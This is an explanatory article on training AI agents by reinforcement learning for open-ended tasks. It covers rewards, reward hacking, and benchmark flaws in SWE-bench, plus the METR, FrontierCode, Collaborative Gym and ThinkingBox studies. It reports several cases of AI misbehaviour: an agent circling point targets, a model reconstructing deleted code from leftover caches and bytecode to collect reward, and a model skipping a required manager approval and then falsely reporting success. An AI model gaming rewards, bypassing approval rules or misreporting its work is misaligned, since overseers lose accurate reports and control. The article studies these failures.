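# Training AI agents on open-ended tasks whose success cannot be specified in advance

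## What is an open-ended task, and why can its success not be specified in advance?

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web or editing files. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or software that comes with tests. Much of the work people want agents to do cannot be scored by a program. An open-ended task is one for which nobody can write a complete scoring rule before the work starts. Examples include writing a research report and handling a customer's complaint well.

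The difficulty is older than AI. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of social policy "wicked", as against the "tame" problems of science, because nobody can describe them definitively and no response to them is simply correct or false. A report for one reader is a far smaller matter than a social policy, but it can resist definitive description in the same way. (Despite its name, "open-ended learning" is a different idea: it concerns agents that keep meeting or inventing new tasks without end, as Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*.)

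### How an agent learns from a reward

Will Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), he describes the training loop. An environment consists of a task, a world to act in (such as a code repository or a set of applications and browser tabs) and a scoring rule. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as the output of a command. This repeats until the attempt ends. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the number the scoring rule gives it is called its reward.

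A reward on its own is hard to learn from, since 0.7 may be a fine score on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. The training procedure therefore compares the reward with a baseline, a figure for how well the agent has been doing, and works with the difference, which is called the advantage:

A = R − b

Here R is the reward and b is the baseline. *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by the researcher Nathan Lambert, uses the simplest baseline, which is the average reward of the batch.

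Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty function in a program, and the scoring rule gives 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any test fails. The agent makes four rollouts, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The procedure then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by a small step that lowers the quantity

L = −average of (A × log p)

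in which p is the probability that the model assigned to everything it wrote in that rollout. Lowering L makes the text and actions of the first and fourth rollouts more probable and those of the other two less probable. Then the agent tries again with the new weights, on this task or others, and the cycle repeats.

If all four rollouts had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the agent would have learned nothing from the task. Because the whole rollout gets one number, a pointless detour in a successful attempt becomes more probable along with the repair. Such accidents tend to average out only over many rollouts. The algorithms Brown mentions in this family (GRPO, REINFORCE and CISPO) differ in how they scale the advantage and limit the size of the step, but they all need a reward that is worth increasing. The calculation doesn't depend on where the reward came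 from, so the update would have been the same if four coin tosses had produced the same 1, 0, 0, 1.

### Rewards that a program can compute

A verifiable reward is a reward computed by a fixed automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." The procedure keeps the existing method of training on human feedback but replaces the reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings, with a verification function.

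Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the contrast with worked examples. A short program can check a model's answer for the sum of all primes below 20 by extracting the final number from the response and comparing it with 77. A few tests can check a function meant to return Fibonacci numbers by running it on inputs with known outputs. But an explanation of opportunity cost has to be scored on clarity, completeness and helpfulness, for which there is no definitive answer to compare against.

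Lambert also reports that the method was nearly called "ground truth rewards", but the name was dropped because not every task it covers has a single right answer. A mathematics exercise does, but a programmer can write a Fibonacci function in many ways, and the same tests accept all the correct ones. Whether a task is open-ended therefore depends on whether someone can write a check that separates good solutions from bad ones, not on how many good solutions exist.

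Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that how well a neural network can learn a job depends on how far it can practise it (quoted in Willison, 2025). He names three conditions for practice. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. The repair task above meets all three.

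### From known answers to unformed goals

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report on a market her company might enter. The first draft opens with thirty pages on the market's size and growth. She doesn't doubt the size, and realises as she reads that she needs to know why two competitors recently left. The second draft explains why, and from it she sees that her decision is about timing and that her board will want the case for waiting a year. The third draft makes that case in four pages, and she is pleased with it. She could not have asked for this report at the start, because she only worked out what she needed by reading the first two drafts.

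Some of what makes the manager's report good can be scored by a rule written in advance. Brown's examples of this kind of scoring are checking a numerical answer, running tests on code and comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. A program could also check that the totals in the report match the spreadsheet behind them.

People recognise other qualities only after the work exists. Brown speaks of looking back at what an agent did and judging it good or bad without having been able to state the rule. There is some direct evidence that even specialists are in this position. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine experienced programmers graded a language model's attempts at a narrow task, picking out named entities from tweets, and used a tool to turn their criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had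 to do some grading to find out what their criteria were. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided that it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The paper calls this "criteria drift". The study was small, with nine people using one tool, but the paper gives a reason to doubt that a longer session would have settled their criteria. The participants were adapting their criteria to what the model happened to produce, so a new model with new kinds of mistakes would lead them to change their criteria again.

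The manager's case goes further, because her goal itself takes shape during the work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who wants a personal essay with "a unique tone". Asked which tone, the user cannot say. One draft is too emotional, the next too distant, and only then does the user discover a wish for something restrained but still revealing. Kim and colleagues write the user's intent at turn t as a set of requirements, Iₜ, which grows as the conversation goes on:

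I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

A requirement can enter the set only if a response asks about it directly or shows something that satisfies it. Users can ask only for what is already in the set, so someone who wants a pet in a poem but has not yet thought of a cat can at most ask for a different pet. The paper acknowledges that the model makes the agent's task easier in one respect, because requirements never leave the set. The model therefore does not cover the manager, who dropped her interest in market size.

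In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked them one question about each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could state a preference, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. None of them could state a preference on all ten features straight away. They went on to state one in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation. The study counted any written preference as a success, so it cannot show that people would have stood by their answers. Still, if people need to see the options before they can say what they want in a sweater, people buying market analysis probably do too.

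The right remedy depends on which of these situations an agent is in. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) compares tools for working with AI and finds that mechanisms that look alike on screen often serve different needs. Some help people discover preferences they have not fully formed, some help them fill in details they have left open, and some help them convey what they have already decided. Better communication at the start meets only the last need. For unformed preferences, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that the AI produce rough drafts early, so that people can recognise what they want before the agent spends effort on the full task.

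There is no sharp boundary between recognising quality afterwards and forming the goal along the way, and criteria drift falls somewhere between the two. But the difference matters for training. If the manager had a stable taste that she could not put into words, her verdicts on a hundred old reports would be a fair guide to her verdict on the next one. If each draft changes what she is looking for, her verdict on the first draft may no longer hold by the third. Karpathy's first condition then fails along with the last, because nobody can reset the manager to how she was before she read anything.

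### Why a more careful specification does not close the gap

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers cannot, in general, solve this problem by writing down more of what the manager would want. The argument comes from the economics and law of contracts. In principle, someone hiring a worker could offer a complete contingent contract, which fixes the worker's pay for every action in every state of the world. A reward function is meant to do the same for an AI agent. But scholars of contracts have long accepted that complete contracts are routinely impossible. The parties cannot imagine everything that might happen, working out and drafting a clause for each contingency costs more than it is worth, and some things that matter to them cannot be described without ambiguity or verified afterwards. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds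 of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these obstacles, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also point out that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. This second point may matter more for the market report, because a longer, more exact brief agreed on the first morning would still have described the thirty pages on market size, only in greater detail.

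People still get useful work out of incomplete contracts, which the paper attributes to shared norms that fill the gaps. In one of its examples, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room for a reward that counts only boxes. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward does not account for the vase. A human worker on the same terms walks around it. Her contract does not mention vases either, but she knows that its terms include not breaking things, and that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she did. The designers could not just add a list of norms to the reward, because norms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for treating trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients.

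This argument predates language model agents, and one part of it is now out of date. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned a good deal about vases and would very likely avoid one without being told to. This knowledge fills some gaps in the agent's understanding of the job, but not the gaps in the reward. If the score counts only boxes, further training on that score still favours whatever moves boxes fastest. The agent also could not have inferred the manager's interest in waiting a year from any general norm.

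Adding rewards for whatever is measurable can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties, strong incentives on those duties draw effort away from the rest. This is one reason to pay teachers a fixed salary instead of paying them by their pupils' test scores. An agent rewarded for the number of sources in a market report would have a similar incentive to add sources and neglect the argument.

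### What training does with an incomplete reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The standard example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use, is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system with the game's points. The system learned to circle a group of point-scoring targets and never finished the race. Reward hacking is also possible in office work. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A check that the file exists will pass this report, and an AI model that grades the report as a whole may pass it too. Training on a check that passes the wrong figure would not favour the correct one.

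Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, express the problem as a gap between two quantities, the true objective r*, which nobody observes, and the proxy r̃ that training uses in its place:

Δ = r* − r̃

Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that score higher on r̃ and lower on r*. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure". According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimising a proxy should at first improve the true objective too, but once the correlation between them breaks down, further optimisation makes the true objective worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to hard optimisation pushing the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where superficial signs of quality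 dominate the score.

A proxy that only partly captures the true reward may not be safe to optimize without limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines a uniform slope over the space of possible behaviours. Unless two slopes point in the same direction or one is flat, some change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem does not show that training will make such a change, and for a finite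 set of policies, useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist.

Researchers disagree about how much these problems affect verifiable rewards. Lambert holds that models are robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code, which is why most developers in those areas don't use a reward model. Wang and colleagues object that checking only the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a valid derivation. This objection matters little for an exercise that asks only for the sum of the primes below 20, but it matters more when the answer is a means to something else, as a passing test suite usually is.

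## How far does passing an automatic check fall short of doing the job?

Software is a good place to measure how much an automatic check leaves out, because many projects have both tests and maintainers, the people who decide whether a change is good enough. A contributor proposes a change in a "pull request", and a maintainer either merges it into the main code or asks for revisions. Maintainers want code that works, but they also want it to leave the rest of the project intact and be easy for others to read and change later.

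### How maintainers judged code that had passed its tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 pull requests written by AI agents. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The pull requests covered 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems taken from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that fail until someone fixes the issue, and others that fail if the fix breaks something else.

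The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI, though METR concedes that they may sometimes have guessed. A survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) suggests that this precaution matters. If a routine cleanup had passed its tests, 86.2% of respondents were willing to accept it without further explanation when a human had written it, but only 73.6% when an AI had.

Maintainers also disagree with one another about good code, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34 of a model's 100 attempts, its adjusted score is 34% / 0.68 = 50%, meaning that its changes are accepted half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because every human change passed the tests.

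After the adjustment, test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than maintainer scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. The 68% baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. Its standard error is about 7 points, which METR's error margins don't include. Even if the true baseline were 55%, a gap of about 16 points would remain.

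Maintainers gave a main reason for each change they rejected. Some changes did not fix the issue or had bugs of their own, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught many of the bugs and breakages, so the gap comes partly from thin tests and partly from qualities that tests don't usually measure. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

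The maintainers objected to more than final details. Even when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. METR also estimated the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

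It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the estimate has maintainer scores rising faster than test scores.

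METR does not conclude that the agents could not write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

### Newer models and stricter criteria

The closest later evidence comes from *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), published by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, working out what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any criterion classed as a "blocker". Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4%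 on the hardest 50.

Working code can still miss a blocker. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, it used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream. This currently gives the same output as using the function for every line, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream.

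Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also puts more weight on things the prompt doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug in parallel code. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3% to 42.8%. Weaker models fell much further, such as Kimi K3, which went from 44.2% to 17.7%.

These scores are not merge rates, and they have no human baseline like METR's 68%. Language models also grade some of the criteria. Cognition sells a coding agent, and the results that Epoch AI, an outside group, lists in *FrontierCode 1.1* come from Cognition's leaderboard. The benchmark gives good reason to think that current models still miss requirements maintainers care about, at least on hard tasks, but it can't be used to determine whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed.

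### Good work that fails the tests

Automatic checks can also reject correct work. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed fair. It later stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

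In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, a problem from the project pylint requires a tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. A problem from sympy describes one fault in a function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

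Such faults are unsurprising because developers wrote the tests to check one specific change after discussing it among themselves, not to define what any acceptable solution would do.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among those that OpenAI did not audit. This matters for METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would also reject anything the tests rejected. In a side check of 27 problems, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change, and correcting for this made little difference. But METR did not choose those problems at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that bad tests are much more common among the problems that models fail. If METR's check missed some bad tests, the maintainers' scores should be somewhat higher and the gap somewhat smaller.

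OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models had seen some of the answers in training. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. High scores on faulty problems may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

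OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have the same faults as those in the older benchmark. But for 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged the main problem to be tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The benchmark can therefore underrate an agent on some tasks and overrate it on others.

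### Counting the person's effort

A rejected first attempt may not matter much if one comment can fix it. But if the maintainer has to spend an afternoon explaining what is wrong, she might have done better to write the code herself. To judge an agent's usefulness, we therefore need to know how much work it leaves for the person as well as how good the result is.

One approach is to time people working with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools. METR started a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judge the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the measured benefit is probably too small.

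Shen, Chen and colleagues propose a more general measure, collaborative effort scaling, in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025). (The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics venue, as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.) They plot the effort a user has put in against the utility of what the user and agent have produced so far. Effort could be the number of times the user steps in or the amount of text she has to read. Utility could be the quality of the current draft, or it could include what she has learned. With a good collaborator, utility keeps rising as she puts in more effort, and she has reason to continue for as long as the task needs.

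Two formulas summarise the curve over N tasks. Let uᵢₖ be the utility reached on task i after round k, where a round ends when one party hands over to the other. Overall utility is the average of the best result on each task:

U = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ uᵢₖ

Refinement gain is the average improvement from the agent's first draft to its best one:

G = (1/N) × Σᵢ (maxₖ uᵢₖ − uᵢ,first)

Suppose the manager's three drafts of the market report score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. On this task U is 0.9 and G is 0.6. If the agent then produced a fourth draft scoring 0.4, neither number would change, because both depend on the best draft so far. The formulas don't penalise an agent for making a good draft worse. They also slightly overstate performance in long conversations, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the first even when the work hasn't improved.

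Shen and colleagues add a measure called "usability drop" to account for users who lose patience. They assume a user quits after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress, and compare the utility at that point with the utility at the end of the full conversation.

### An agent and a simulated user plan a trip

Shen and colleagues tried out these measures in Collaborative Gym, which Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Collaborative Gym*. It gives a person and an agent a shared workspace, such as a text editor or a data notebook, where both can act at any time. Besides working on the task, the agent can send a message or wait. The software notifies it when the shared workspace changes, when a message arrives or when nothing has happened for a while. The last notice keeps a session from stalling when each is waiting for the other.

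Shen and colleagues tested agents on travel planning. An agent received a vague request, such as a five-day trip from Omaha to Michigan, and worked on it for up to 30 rounds with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, which had been given the traveller's preferences. They calculated a plan's utility as the average of two pass rates, one for common sense and one for the traveller's constraints, and used the number of rounds as a proxy for effort.

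Four models each worked alone and as two kinds of collaborative agent. The one-stage agent chose its next action directly, while the two-stage agent first decided whether to work on the plan, write to the user or wait.

| Model | Alone | One-stage, first draft | One-stage, best draft | Two-stage, first draft | Two-stage, best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.647 | 0.681 |
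| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.450 | 0.647 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.539 |

The refinement gains were small, between 0.024 and 0.054, and performance levelled off after about five rounds. Access to a user who knew the preferences did not always help. The one-stage agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse than the same model alone, and GPT-4o and Llama gained little or nothing, partly because they tended to get stuck repeating actions. With Claude Sonnet 4, the one-stage and two-stage agents finished with similar scores, but a user who quit early would have fared worse with the two-stage agent, whose plans were then 35% below their final score, compared with 21% for the one-stage agent.

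Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users might behave quite differently, and travel planning is only one kind of task. The simulation also leaves out much of what motivated the paper, such as the example of a client who asks for financial advice and then realises she had misjudged her risk tolerance. The simulated traveller's preferences are fixed from the start, and the score measures whether the plan satisfies them. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can draw out existing preferences, but not whether it can help someone form them.

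### Results with real people

Shao and colleagues ran their own tests on travel planning, data analysis and writing the related-work section of a research paper. They report that, with simulated users, collaborative agents finished fewer tasks but usually did better work on those they finished. The comparison depends heavily on how one counts unfinished tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own delivered 99% of its travel plans, and those plans scored 0.577 on average. The simpler collaborative agent delivered only 68%, with an average of 0.653. If missing plans count as zero, the averages fall to 0.57 for the agent working alone and 0.44 for the collaborative one, so collaboration made the results worse. Shen and colleagues do count missing plans as zero, which probably explains much of their low score for this agent. With the extra planning step, the collaborative agent scores higher than the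 agent working alone by either method.

Shao and colleagues then recruited 99 people, who completed 150 sessions with a two-stage agent running on GPT-4o. Participants compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent had made from the initial request alone. They preferred the joint result in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data analysis sessions and 66% of the writing sessions. All 150 sessions ended with a finished product, because real people continued the work when the agent faltered.

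This is good evidence that people got better results by taking part, but some of the improvement was their own work. Between 21% and 32% of the participants' actions were direct changes or searches in the workspace rather than messages to the agent. Participants were least satisfied with the process in the writing task (3.06 out of 5), because many knew the field and had to direct the agent step by step.

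The agents also made many mistakes in working with users. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, such as not telling the user that a job was finished, and situational awareness failures in 40%, such as asking again for something the user had already explained. GPT-4o is now an old model, but in a talk that Snorkel AI published as *Collaborative Gym* (2026), Yijia Shao said that many such problems still occurred with GPT-5.5.

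METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to plotting Shen and colleagues' curve with real people. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The experiment was a pilot, and its goal was easy to measure. To run a similar experiment on writing a market report, researchers would first have to decide how to score the drafts.

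### When the same checks become rewards

These experiments measured finished models and did not train any agents, so their implications for training have to be inferred. For faulty tests the inference is simple, because training uses whatever reward the tests return. Suppose an agent makes four correct attempts at the pylint problem, but only one happens to give its function the name the tests expect, `get_annotation`. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average of 0.25 gives an advantage of +0.75 for that attempt and −0.25 for each of the others, so training would make three correct solutions less likely. If none of the four had used the expected name, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from them.

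Changes that pass the tests but that a maintainer would reject earn the same reward as changes she would merge, so the reward doesn't favor the better code. An agent trained on tests may still write good code, because developers also use other kinds of training and some of the skill gained on checkable tasks may carry over to the rest of the job. Either could explain the differences in code quality that METR found between GPT-5 and Anthropic's models, and the study could not separate the two effects.

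The link between training and poor collaboration is more speculative. In the talk, Shao suggested that agents are bad at judging when to act and when to wait "probably" because developers train them to complete tasks, while in a team it is sometimes best to leave part of the work to the human. This is plausible, but better prompting can also help without new training. The two-stage agent used an extra prompt asking the model to decide whether to act, write or wait, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score in the travel experiment from 0.450 to 0.687. To test Shao's explanation, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, rewarding one for finishing tasks alone and the other for what it achieves with a partner, and then compare how well each works with real users.

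## Can open-ended work be turned into tasks that can be checked?

Developers can sometimes train an agent on open-ended work by changing the task so that a program can compute the reward, while keeping as much of the original work as they can. Every method of doing this leaves out some of what made the work open-ended. How much that matters depends on whether agents learn the missing part anyway.

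### Starting from finished work

Brown recommends building tasks backwards from work that already exists. For a research task, the developer picks a document and has a model write a question that the document answers. Other models that can see the document confirm that the question is answerable. The agent then gets the question without the document and has to find the supporting material itself. The agent may need a long search to find the document, but its answer is easy to check with the document at hand.

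Suppose the document is a filing in which one of the manager's two departed competitors blames its exit on a new licensing rule. A developer could ask the agent which rule drove the company out and compare its answer with the filing. This would train the agent to do some of the research behind the manager's second draft. But the developer supplies the question, while the manager found hers only by reading a draft about something else. The developer would also be treating the filing as true, although a good analyst might doubt a company's account of its own failure.

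Merged pull requests can also be turned into checkable tasks because they come with a description, the changed code and tests. The developer can remove the new code, keep the tests and ask the agent to restore what is missing. A solution must exist, since the project once contained one. However, the tests come from one particular change, so these tasks can have the same faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

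Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company, which makes a code editor, produces checkable coding tasks in bulk. An agent receives a working codebase with many tests and deletes code so that particular features disappear while everything else still runs. Composer, the company's coding model, then has to write the features again, and the tests provide the reward. Cursor needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and feature deletion was one of several ways of making them.

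Deleting a feature doesn't always remove every trace of it. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a tool that tracks what kinds of data each function accepts. It worked out the cache's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, meaning its name and inputs. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. In training, this earns a reward for recovering the old solution when the purpose was to practise writing a new one, though a programmer who did the same to rescue a real project might deserve praise. Any task that developers make by removing a known solution carries this risk.

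Cursor found both cases with agent-based monitoring tools. Brown also advises developers to test each environment with a small training run and look at how the agent's behaviour changes, because some flaws appear only once the agent starts to exploit them during training.

Even when the feature is deleted perfectly cleanly, the task leaves out the decision about what to build, because the tests define what the feature should do before the agent starts. In ordinary software work, someone has to make that decision and may change it after trying the first version.

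### Building a world with a known answer

Documents and code are easy to copy, but a developer can't reset a live booking system after every attempt. Brown's solution is to simulate the system behind the agent's tools, using records of real use to make the simulation more faithful. Because the developer controls everything in the simulation, she can plant an answer, such as the one order that matches a customer's complaint, and then write a request that leads to it.

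In real use, a request may have no solution. An agent trained only on solvable requests might learn to keep trying when it should say that the request can't be met. Developers can include impossible requests in training, but only the kinds they think of.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe a Microsoft system called ThinkingBox, which does include requests that the agent should refuse. The agent talks to a simulated user and works with the simulated records of a shop, a travel company, a car insurer or an internal support desk. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with what they ought to be. The reward is

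V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

where each check c is 1 if the agent satisfied it and 0 if not. A single failure therefore makes the whole reward zero. The agent may take any permitted route to the right records, but it earns nothing if it also changes something it should have left alone.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who has booked a hotel suite for $1,450 and asks for a deluxe room instead. Under the company's rules, a manager must approve the change first. The open model Qwen3.8-27B skipped this step in 15 of 20 attempts. It changed the room, refunded money, closed the ticket as solved and reported success to the traveller, so someone who read only the final message would have thought the job had gone well.

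The researchers then trained this model for 50 steps on 187 tasks from outside the benchmark. To choose them, they had the untrained model attempt each candidate several times, and kept tasks where its success rate most likely lay between 8% and 90%, so that a group of rollouts would usually include both passes and failures. After training, the model left the hotel booking and its payments untouched in all 20 attempts. Its results on the 507 benchmark tasks, with 20 attempts at each, changed as follows:

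| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Li and colleagues report the share of successful attempts, while Kundu and Milletari report the number of tasks passed on every attempt. The last row comes from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

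The main improvement is in reliability. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task has only a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row, so the increase from 38 to 107 tasks passed every time is substantial. The best models are still far ahead on this measure. According to PyTorchKR, GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time, even though its average success rate of 58.31% was slightly lower than the trained model's.

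The checks mainly cover the records. Only 30 of the 507 tasks also grade the agent's final message, so in the others an agent can confuse or annoy the customer and still earn the full reward. The simulated user is cooperative and never changes goals. Li and colleagues also discarded candidate tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes they could not verify. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means ThinkingBox covers the least open-ended part of office work.

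Checks of this kind also need a correct answer key. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes training a model to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Experts first had to remove errors from the training data, because a wrong answer in the key rewards wrong queries. The model then exceeded the human benchmark of 92.96%. Developers of simulated businesses have to write the answer keys themselves and can make the same mistakes.

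### Taking the check from a good answer

Written work often leaves no database to check, so *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its checks from three good reference answers to each prompt. A language model lists the key points that an answer must address and picks out short keywords for each. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. The model also writes small programs to check style, such as length and formatting. All this happens before training, so computing the reward requires no AI judge. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

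The content score takes the order of the keywords into account. For each key point it is

s = LCS / max(n, m)

where n is the number of keywords in the reference, m is the number in the agent's answer, counting repeats, and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest run of keywords that appears in the same order in both (other keywords may come in between).

Suppose the reference for the market report explains the competitors' departure with the keywords "rival", "exit", "price war" and "margin". An answer with all four in this order scores 1. An answer that swaps the middle two scores 3/4, because only three can match in order. Repeating the whole list three times lowers the score to 4/12, because the answer then has 12 keywords but still matches only four.

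Jiang and colleagues also tried rewarding an answer simply for the share of keywords it contained. The model learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. Its average score over five open-ended benchmarks was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method and 18.1 with no content reward.

But a sentence can have the right keywords in the right order and still be wrong. "The rivals' exit had nothing to do with a price war or thin margins" gets the same content score as a sentence claiming the opposite. A report with a better explanation than the references would score badly if that explanation required different words.

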